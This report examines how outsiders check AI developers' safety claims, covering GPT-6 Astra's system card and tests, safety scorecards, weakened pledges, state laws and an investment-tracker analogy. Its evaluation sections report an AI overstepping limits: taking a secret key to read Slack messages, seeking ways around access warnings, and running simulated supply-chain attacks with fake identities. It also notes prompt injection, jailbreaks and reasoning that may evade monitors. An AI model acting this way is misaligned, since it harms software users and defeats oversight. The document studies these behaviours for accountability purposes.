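On September 9, six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card's alignment section to explain that it had developed the honeypot test after the Hugging Face incident and had not built training exercises to match the test. Astra's training did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks, so the test measures whether that training carries over to an unfamiliar situation. OpenAI says it built the tests of blocked actions and of warnings after Astra's training had ended, but it says only that the honeypot test came after the incident.

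The revision also added caveats to the claim. OpenAI wrote that a rate of zero does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, because the test covers two planted services in unusually hard hacking challenges. It said readers should also consider Astra's remaining failures, signs that it recognized tests, and the limits of monitoring. The launch post does not include these caveats beside the 0% figure.

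Some of those remaining failures came from a much broader test, in which OpenAI took 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks and simulated how Astra and Sol would have continued them. Its monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's responses (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In the test where the models encountered warnings, such as a message denying access, Astra looked for a way around the restriction in 19% of cases and Sol in 64%.

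OpenAI made another correction on September 22, when it found that it had misconfigured Astra's run of HealthBench, a test of health advice. The system card now gives Astra 64.7 on the version for clinicians, compared with 63.4 in the launch post.

### AISI's opposite result

AISI also found that Astra stayed within its task less often than Sol did. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests from before the public release. AISI asked the model to complete a hacking evaluation in which other AI models simulated everything it interacted with, so it couldn't reach any real system. OpenAI's classifiers for blocking cyberattacks were off.

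A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that other people rely on. Astra completed such an attack on a simulated project outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI tested it on fewer scenarios. Astra typically created fake identities to submit its code and sometimes built trust with harmless contributions first. In some runs it argued against security reviewers who had correctly spotted the problem.

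Both results can be correct. OpenAI's honeypot was part of the test's own infrastructure, while AISI's targets were other people's software projects. Training may have taught Astra to leave the honeypot alone without teaching it to avoid attacking those projects. AISI's 29.2% also counts completed attacks, and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts. Sol may have been nearly as willing to attack as Astra but less able to finish.

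The wording of the task had a large effect as well.

| Set of runs | What AISI told Astra | Runs with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in OpenAI's system card | Nothing about internet access | 60 of 499 (12%) |
| Reported in OpenAI's system card | Explicitly no internet access | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
| Ten scenarios most likely to trigger attacks | Original instructions | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| Ten scenarios most likely to trigger attacks | Anything not listed is out of scope | 4 of 49 (8%) |

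A tester could therefore report almost any rate from 0.4% to 52% for the same model by choosing the scenarios and instructions. The 12% in the system card and the 29.2% in AISI's later report probably also differ because of the scenarios or ways of counting used.

Astra often asked for permission first. The only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgment, and Constantin reports that Astra sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that no human had written it. Astra also often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, which AISI says may explain some of the attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that the environment is simulated, the 29.2% figure is a poor guide to real use. But after its July incident, AISI had good reason not to test this on the open internet.

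OpenAI included AISI's early findings in the system card, although they conflict with the message of its launch post, which gives only the 0% figure.

### Outside tests that mostly agreed

The system card summarizes other outside tests of Astra. Gray Swan, a security company, tested Astra's resistance to prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains hidden instructions for the model. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, tested its refusals, and Apollo Research tested it for deception. AISI measured how well Astra can control its written reasoning, which matters because a model with more control may be able to hide its plans from a monitor.

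| Tester | Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Prompt injection succeeds within 15 attempts (lower is better) | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| SecureBio | Refuses harmful biology requests (higher is better) | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio | Allows harmless biology requests (higher is better) | 99% | 95.3% |
| Apollo Research | Falsifies data in a simulated research task (lower is better) | 36% | 0.17% |
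| AISI | Follows instructions about how to write its reasoning (lower is better) | 48% | 93% |

The first four rows match the direction of OpenAI's own results, including the unfavorable finding that Astra refused slightly more harmless biology requests than Sol. The last row supports OpenAI's warning that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, although AISI did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor.

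The outside results differ from OpenAI's more in level than in direction. In OpenAI's own test of prompt injection, Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks. If each attack has a 0.21% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 15 succeeds is 3.1%. Gray Swan's figure for 15 attempts, 8.5%, is still higher, which is unsurprising because it had selected its 1,810 attacks from earlier competitions. But most of the apparent difference between 0.21% and 8.5% could come from allowing 15 attempts instead of one. In biology, OpenAI rated 99.8% of Astra's responses to the most severe requests as safe, compared with 82.9% in SecureBio's test. SecureBio decided for itself which requests a model should refuse, and its list may include some that OpenAI's policy allows.

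In Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. Apollo had only three days for the tests, with access to Astra's reasoning on two of them, and 41% to 51% of Astra's samples at the highest effort settings included a statement that it was being tested.

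Four private companies also looked for jailbreaks. OpenAI let them see which layer of safeguards had blocked each request, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that helped with writing cyberattacks, and the company then added protections against them. That search had access to Astra's reasoning and the internal safety policies, and one part of it used about 200,000 GPU-hours. The four companies' failure to find a qualifying jailbreak may therefore reflect limits on their time and access as much as the strength of Astra's safeguards.

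An earlier case also shows the value of access. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI described government tests of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with a way of hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI, which had access to nonpublic details of the safeguards, reported more than a dozen weaknesses in the protections against biological misuse. The resulting changes made the product safer, but they also prevent anyone from repeating the original tests on the version customers now use.

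### Reviews of risk reports

A risk report sets out a developer's whole argument that a model is safe enough to use. An outside reviewer can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence without rerunning every test. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work. The company judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. METR reviewed a fuller version than the public one and agreed with the conclusion, but had reservations about some of the arguments and evidence. Reviewers can find gaps in the reasoning this way, but they still have to trust the developer for facts they can't check.

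OpenAI wrote an internal Safeguards Report for Astra, which its leaders used when they decided to release the model. The full report contains details that could help attackers, and OpenAI published a summary in the system card. OpenAI also shared its detailed scenarios for biological attacks with selected outsiders, who gave feedback on them. This review was narrower than METR's, because someone can find a scenario realistic without judging whether the safeguards would stop it.

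Outsiders have also tested the evidence behind OpenAI's judgement that Astra is at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in its FrontierCyber suite, which uses real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top category. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, whereas OpenAI's experts reported that Astra broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The two may have used different targets, time limits or definitions of "hardened".

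AISI later provided stronger support for OpenAI's judgement of what Astra can do. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, whose design had gone through a security review. Both Astra models solved it. AISI turned the safeguards off, so the result does not support OpenAI's claim that the safeguards are sufficient.

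### How much developers report about social impacts

An unusually large number of outsiders tested Astra. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) looked more broadly, at 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 from developers, and 20 from both.

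The study covered seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Researchers scored each report on each topic from 0 to 3. A report scored 0 if it contained nothing on the topic, 1 if it contained a vague mention, 2 if it gave a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 if it gave enough detail to understand the result. The researchers also interviewed ten people from organizations that develop models.

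First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. These scores measure how much detail a report gives, not whether its results are correct. The quarterly figures for the 186 launch reports average only 0.56, so the 0.77 presumably includes developers' later publications. The comparison favors outsiders because the researchers searched for third-party studies by topic and kept only peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards. A paper they found by searching for bias would naturally discuss bias in detail, while a launch report has to cover every topic and gets a 0 for each one it leaves out.

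The trend in the launch reports is less affected by these problems. The yearly averages below combine the study's quarterly figures.

| Year | Models | Environmental costs | Bias | Sensitive content | All seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

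Reuel and colleagues also found the decline within individual companies, so new developers that never reported much may explain only part of it. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its early Llama models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent release. One interviewee said that "the environment has become a touchy subject" and that companies leave it out to avoid looking bad. However, the average for bias rose to 1.09 in the last quarter, although that covers only 11 models.

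Outsiders can run their own bias tests when a developer's are missing, but they can't fill gaps on energy use or working conditions, because only the developer has the records. Just 8% of the launch reports mentioned the people who label data and moderate content, and third parties had published almost nothing about them.

### Why the databases seem to disagree

These findings seem to conflict with the EvalEval Coalition's figure that developers are the only source for just 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks. By that figure, outsiders seem to cover safety well, but many of the safety claims for Astra rest on tests that only OpenAI can run.

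The likely explanation is that the Coalition's database misses those tests. It gets its results from testing software, leaderboards and volunteers, which mostly cover public benchmarks. A private test that appears only in a system card, like OpenAI's honeypot, would enter the database only if someone added it. Suppose the database has 1,000 safety results and developers are the only source for 8 of them, or 0.8%. If system cards contain another 500 results that no outsider has reproduced, the true share is 508 out of 1,500, or 34%.

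The social-impact study left out reports by AISI, METR and Apollo because they cover topics such as biological weapons, so it doesn't measure outside testing of the most severe risks.

Nearly every combination of model and benchmark in the whole database has only one source. For most safety results, that source is an outsider, and the developer has published no score to compare with it. So the 0.8% also doesn't mean that outsiders have checked the other 99.2% of developers' safety claims.

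## Safety promises and statements tracked over time

To check a safety promise, outsiders have to compare what a company said it would do with what it did. Several groups have tried this, mostly with scorecards that grade many companies at once.

### What makes a promise checkable

A promise is checkable if it specifies who will do what, by when, and what evidence outsiders will see. Sixteen AI companies made such a promise at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, in France, according to the text in Stein-Perlman's *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* (2024). A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, explains how a company will test for such risks and respond to them.

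The White House had obtained a vaguer set of commitments in July 2023. In one passage, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Seven companies signed at first and nine joined later, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

| Element | Seoul promise | White House commitment |
|---|---|---|
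| Actor | Each company that signed | Each company that signed |
| Act | Publish a safety framework | "Empower" a team |
| Deadline | The summit in France | None |
| Evidence | A public document | None specified |

When the French summit opened on February 10, 2025, anyone could check a company's website for a framework. There is no similar test for the White House commitment to empower safety teams, because a company could claim to have met it by hiring one more content moderator or by letting its safety team block releases.

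Some promises depend on an event instead of a date. For example, a company may promise to stop training if a model becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready. Outsiders can check such a promise only if they can tell whether the event has happened, which is hard before the company releases the model.

People can also disagree about whether a company has kept a fairly clear promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published policies in 2025. By then, twenty had agreed to the Seoul commitments. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen had not kept every part of the promise. Its examples included Meta and xAI, which both appear in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published documents. The two groups measured different things, since a company can publish a document that leaves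 out much of what it promised to include.

### How the main scorecards work

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* about twice a year. The latest edition (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous abilities and whether its whistleblowing policy is public. Staff collect public documents and send each company a survey. Seven outside experts then grade the companies in six domains and decide for themselves how much each indicator matters, though not every expert grades every domain. The overall score is the average of the domain scores, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

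Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both Cs. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add information, and their scores rose by almost 10 points on average during that phase. IBM finished with 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14.

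Wang and colleagues used a similar method for the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked each against what the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest at 13%. The average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

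The researchers in that study gave a zero whenever they found too little public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so a zero doesn't mean that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. When Wan and colleagues later asked about protection against theft, some companies disclosed their measures for the first time, and 8 of 13 received the point. Some of those companies may have had the same protections all along.

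AI Lab Watch, largely the work of Zach Stein-Perlman, listed actions that companies could take to reduce extreme risks and scored seven companies on them. In a July 2025 copy of the site (Stein-Perlman, 2025), Google DeepMind scored 26% for planning, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI 0%. For sharing information about risks, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 32% and DeepMind 13%. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman admitted to not feeling great about the numbers and described the site mainly as a collection of information. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining it in September 2025.

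The Midas Project also built Watchtower, which logs changes to AI companies' published policies, including unannounced ones. It is closer to the web archives that revealed OpenAI's edits to the Astra launch post than to a scorecard.

| Scorecard | Companies | Scored by | Latest edition | Maintained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | 9 | Expert panel, letter grades | July 2026 | Yes |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | 13 | Researchers, 100 yes-or-no indicators | December 2025 | Yes, roughly yearly |
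| AI Lab Watch | 7 | One author, percentages | September 2025 | No |
| White House commitments | 16 | Researchers, 30 yes-or-no indicators | Evidence to December 2024 | One-off study |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | 16 | The Midas Project, by parts of the promise | February 2025 report | Unclear |

The Future of Life Institute took over the list of safety research from AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that has closed, and added newer papers and more companies. For safety frameworks, it uses indicators from SaferAI, a nonprofit that updated its own ratings in July 2026.

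### Whether the company or the scoring rule changed

The average score on the Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Stanford announced the 2025 result under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. But only 9 of the index's 100 indicators had stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the researchers had rewritten, split or merged older ones to make the other 36. Some indicators became stricter. In 2024 a company could get a point for loosely describing what its model could do, whereas in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

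The list of companies had also changed. Nine of the 13 appear in both editions, and the four new to the index averaged only 21.5.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
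| Average | 55 | 49 | −6 |

For the same nine companies, the fall is 6 points instead of 17, so most of the headline decline comes from scoring different companies. The remaining 6 points could reflect stricter rules, less disclosure or both.

Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. The researchers had to compile the initial reports for Anthropic and Mistral themselves, which probably lowered both companies' scores. A company that refuses to submit a report is less transparent in that respect, but it may publish as much elsewhere as before.

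A few companies have clearly disclosed less over time. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. To find out how common this is, the researchers could rescore the 2024 reports under the 2025 rules, much as Epoch AI retested older models after upgrading its harness.

The AI Safety Index is easier to compare over time because the latest edition kept 35 indicators and added only two, on safety incidents and military use. The panel also gained one member. Between December 2025 and July 2026, five grades changed, while Anthropic stayed at C+, Google DeepMind at C and Alibaba Cloud at D-.

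| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change in score implied by the grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | Fell by at least 0.02 |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | Rose by 0.32 at most |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | Fell by at least 0.12 |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | Fell by at least 0.35 |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | Fell by at least 0.53 |

OpenAI's lower grade may mean little, because its score was only 0.02 points short of another C+. DeepSeek's fall is harder to dismiss. Both new indicators are in the Current Harms domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. For that domain alone to explain the fall, DeepSeek's score in it would have had to drop by about 3.2 points, from at least an A- to its present D-. More likely, DeepSeek did worse in several domains or the experts graded more strictly, perhaps because they expect more of a company as its models improve. xAI also left the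 survey unanswered for the first time since the first edition, so the experts had less information about it.

Since the first edition in 2024, Anthropic has improved slightly and Meta more clearly. Anthropic got a C and Meta an F in that edition, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

### Late and missing system cards

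Developers publish their capability results much more reliably than their risk results. Wan and colleagues found that when companies released their main model, 12 of 13 reported capability tests, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) reported risk tests.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short version of a system card, about three weeks later. The company told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. But ordinary users already had access to the model, so they were exposed to any risks before they could read about them.

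In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. The company said the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. This fits the wording of the White House commitments, which originally applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". But that wording also lets a developer decide which of its models require a report.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said in the meantime that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. Outsiders could not check this without the results. xAI also missed a deadline of its own. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months, but it took about six.

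These cases are easy to document because releases and system cards both have public dates. But publishing late or on time doesn't show how thoroughly a company tested or whether it skipped any tests.

### Rewritten commitments

Companies can avoid breaking a safety promise by changing it. The July 2026 AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios interpreted this in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

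Anthropic made the best-known change in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023, the company had promised not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safety measures for them. The new version dropped the promise to stop even if competitors continued. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going. The company said it would still consider a delay if it was ahead of competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to report regularly on the risks of its models.

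The argument has some merit, because if the most cautious developer stops and the others don't, the leading models will come from less cautious companies. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the original promise in 2023. People who relied on that promise now have reason to doubt other pledges that would be expensive to keep.

The new policy is also harder to check. To check the old one, an outsider had to know how dangerous a model was and whether its safeguards were adequate, and now they would also have to know whether Anthropic's leaders believe they are ahead. The promised risk reports are easier to track, since anyone can see whether they appear on time.

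OpenAI had added a similar condition to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Outsiders can look for the announcement, but they would find it much harder to judge whether two companies' safeguards are comparable.

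Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have since expressed support for a coordinated pause or slowdown. According to the Future of Life Institute, these proposals depend on competitors in several countries stopping together, and they don't specify what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide. None of the proposals is a checkable promise by the definition above.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the grading panel, argues on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. That goes further than the change in wording shows, because a company that drops a promise to pause may still hold back a dangerous model.

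### Do scorecards reward paperwork?

Critics object that a company can raise its score by writing policies without making its models any safer. Graders mostly read documents and can't see whether companies follow them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims independently and has to assume official reports are truthful. On the Transparency Index, companies gained almost 10 points simply by discussing their initial scores with the researchers. Large companies can also afford more people to write policies and answer surveys.

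The Safety Index's reviewers considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable as written, but said that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what a person may say about the company.

Stein-Perlman complained in 2024 that people noticed which companies had safety plans but paid almost no attention to what the plans said or whether the companies followed them.

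Defenders of scorecards reply that documents make later checks possible. Because Anthropic had put its original promise to pause in writing, outsiders could see that the company had weakened it. A company that never publishes a safety framework has none to break, so if scorecards gave no credit for publishing one, the safest choice for a company's reputation would be to promise nothing.

Good scorecards also cover the documents' contents and, where possible, results. The Safety Index's Current Harms domain includes four sets of outside safety benchmarks, along with companies' records on incidents, privacy and military work. Companies' grades in this domain don't always match their grades for safety frameworks.

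| Company | Safety Frameworks | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F |

Meta has a much better framework grade than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, neither of which has published a framework, but a worse grade on current harms. If the experts had rewarded only written policies, Meta would probably have the better grade in both domains. Companies at the top and bottom of the table have similar grades in the two domains. This could be because careful companies also write good policies, or because a company's reputation influences the experts in both domains.

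The objection is therefore strongest when people treat an overall grade as a measure of a model's safety. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the grades don't certify the safety of individual models. A C+ summarizes experts' opinions of a company's published policies, research, governance and test results. Someone deciding whether to use a particular model would learn more from the domain grades and the evidence behind them.

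### When a promise becomes a legal duty

Until January 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked little more than bad publicity. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, now requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The law's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

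SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. It doesn't cover most of the claims in a launch post. An inflated coding score, for example, would fall under ordinary false advertising laws.

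The law also addresses late system cards by requiring developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments. OpenAI's reason for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1 would no longer be enough on its own, because the law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. Google's argument about experimental releases might still work in some cases, since providing a model mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment.

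Companies may still weaken their promises, and the state doesn't have to approve their justification. But a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so trackers no longer have to discover the change themselves. Because companies must comply with their frameworks, they also have a reason to write vague ones, which are harder to break.

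In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its public Preparedness Framework required, Fortune reported. OpenAI had classified the model as High risk for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required protections against the model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI denied the violation, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. Only OpenAI had the full evidence about how independently the model could work.

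Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so a watchdog group can publicize a suspected violation but can't sue under the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. For the largest companies, the prospect of an official investigation is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

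New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California generally allows 15 days to report incidents. New York can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to internal records could examine evidence of the kind missing from the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, such as test results and the reasoning behind a release decision. How much the audits reveal will depend on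 what auditors are allowed to see, how much of their findings becomes public, and how independent they are of the companies that pay them.

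## Lessons from investment-performance monitors

Most trackers of AI developers are only a few years old, so nobody knows yet what decades of tracking would achieve. Investment trackers have a much longer record. Since 1980, Mark Hulbert, an American financial writer, has compared the claims of investment newsletters with their results. These newsletters sell investment advice, and their publishers advertise their past returns, much as AI developers publish their own benchmark scores.

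Hulbert had the idea at an investment conference in 1979, where one newsletter editor after another described how much money his advice would have made people. Hulbert recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *If You Want His Advice* (1998) that the claims contradicted each other. Regulators did little to check such claims. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled in Lowe v. SEC that publishers of impersonal investment advice did not have to register as investment advisers, which left most newsletters outside the advertising rules for people who manage money.

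### How Hulbert measured a newsletter

The Hulbert Financial Digest subscribed to newsletters anonymously and in different ZIP codes, so that publishers couldn't send it their advice early. The subscriptions cost about $20,000 a year in the late 1990s, when it was tracking 160 of the roughly 500 newsletters on sale. Most of the others gave advice too vague to turn into a portfolio. An AI tracker can copy this method by paying for an ordinary account under a name the developer doesn't recognize.

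The digest priced each trade on the day an ordinary subscriber could first have acted on the advice. Suppose a newsletter recommends a stock at $50, but the price is $53 when the issue arrives. If the stock later reaches $60, the publisher can advertise a gain of 20%, while a subscriber made 13%. Hulbert's current company, Hulbert Ratings, still follows this rule. According to its *How We Calculate Newsletters' Track Records*, it uses that day's closing price for advice received during trading hours, the average of that day's high and low prices for advice received before the market opens, and the next day's average for advice received after the market closes.

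Hulbert also deducts trading costs. In 1998 he charged 0.75% for each purchase or sale of stock, so a newsletter that replaced its whole portfolio four times a year lost 6% a year to commissions. The rate is now 0.05%, and the same newsletter would lose 0.4%. He also makes each price slightly worse to account for the gap between buying and selling prices, but he ignores taxes.

In the 1980s, critics objected that Hulbert assumed discount brokers' rates of about 1%, instead of the 2% or 3% that full-service brokers charged. The lower rate favored newsletters that traded often. Hulbert replied that someone who already pays for a newsletter has no reason to pay for a broker's research too, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The fellow who tracks how newsletters perform*.

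When a newsletter had no model portfolio, Hulbert built one from the securities it rated highest. If it listed 50 stocks as "buy" and 50 as "hold", he bought only the 50 rated "buy". Publishers who thought this misrepresented their advice could explain in the newsletter how subscribers should turn it into a portfolio, and Hulbert then followed those instructions. AI trackers could similarly settle some disputes about harnesses by using special settings only if the developer recommends them to all its customers.

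Some newsletters had several portfolios, which gave them several chances to come first, so Hulbert ranked each newsletter on a composite of all its portfolios. A newsletter's portfolios can perform very differently. The data in *Market Timing Ability and Volatility Implied in Investment Newsletters' Asset Allocation Recommendations* (Graham and Harvey, 1994) included seven entries from one adviser, Bob Nurock. One had gained 22.5% a year since 1980, while another had lost 11.8% a year.

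### Returns adjusted for risk

A newsletter can raise its returns by telling subscribers to borrow money and buy more stocks, which takes no skill and multiplies their losses when prices fall. The Prudent Speculator was the best-performing newsletter over the 15 years before Hulbert's 1998 interview, and for much of that time its portfolio was almost twice as large as the money invested. In the crash of October 1987, the portfolio lost around 60% in one day.

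Hulbert therefore published a second ranking, which compared each newsletter's return per unit of risk with that of the Wilshire 5000, an index of the whole American stock market. The results below cover the ten years to November 1997.

| Newsletter | Annual return | Risk-adjusted rating (index = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| OTC Insight | 29.7% | 78.1 |
| The Prudent Speculator | 27.7% | 79.1 |
| MPT Review | 26.6% | 84.2 |
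| New Issues | 22.7% | 89.4 |
| BI Research | 21.2% | 73.6 |
| Fidelity Monitor | 18.2% | 106.2 |
| No-Load Fund Investor | 14.0% | 100.3 |
| Wilshire 5000 index | 18.2% | 100.0 |

The first five rows show the newsletters with the highest returns. All five easily beat the index, but did worse than it once Hulbert adjusted for risk. Of the 62 newsletters he had tracked for at least ten years, only Fidelity Monitor and No-Load Fund Investor had a rating above 100.

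Even this careful comparison depended on the dates it covered. Its ten-year period began about six weeks after the 1987 crash, so the table excludes The Prudent Speculator's worst day.

### Who paid for the digest

Readers paid for the digest at first. In 1998 a subscription cost $135 a year, so Hulbert needed about 150 subscribers to pay for the newsletters he monitored, before paying any staff. CBS MarketWatch, a financial news company, bought the digest in 2002, and Dow Jones bought MarketWatch in 2005.

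The new owner, MarketWatch, included paid advertisements in its *Directory* of newsletters, and the digest tracked many of the newsletters listed there. MarketWatch also published its own newsletters, which could compete with those that Hulbert rated.

Dow Jones closed the digest at the start of 2016 because the company did not consider it profitable, according to Hulbert in Kiplinger's *Investment Newsletters Lose Their Referee*. In the last issue, Hulbert wrote that the digest had been revolutionary in 1980 but seemed less necessary now that investors had so much data. He described this as the market's judgment, not quite as his own. Demand for a tracker can fall even while claims remain hard to check, because readers who can look up any number for free may not pay someone to verify them.

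Hulbert then founded Hulbert Ratings, which took over the digest's calculations and still publishes new results. Newsletters now pay to have their performance tracked, and all pay the same flat fee.

### Thirteen newsletters in 2026

Hulbert Ratings' *Performance through 1-31-2026 from when Hulbert began tracking newsletter* (2026) covers 13 newsletters, compared with 160 in 1998. The 13 newsletters' average annual gains are below. The Sharpe ratio is the return above that of a safe investment, such as Treasury bills, divided by the volatility of the returns. A higher ratio means more return for the same risk.

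| Newsletter | Tracked since | Annual gain | Wilshire 5000 | Difference (points) | Sharpe ratio | Index's Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Prudent Speculator | June 1980 | 14.5% | 12.0% | +2.6 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| NoLoad FundX | June 1980 | 12.2% | 12.0% | +0.3 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Investment Quality Trends | Dec. 1985 | 11.5% | 11.3% | +0.2 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
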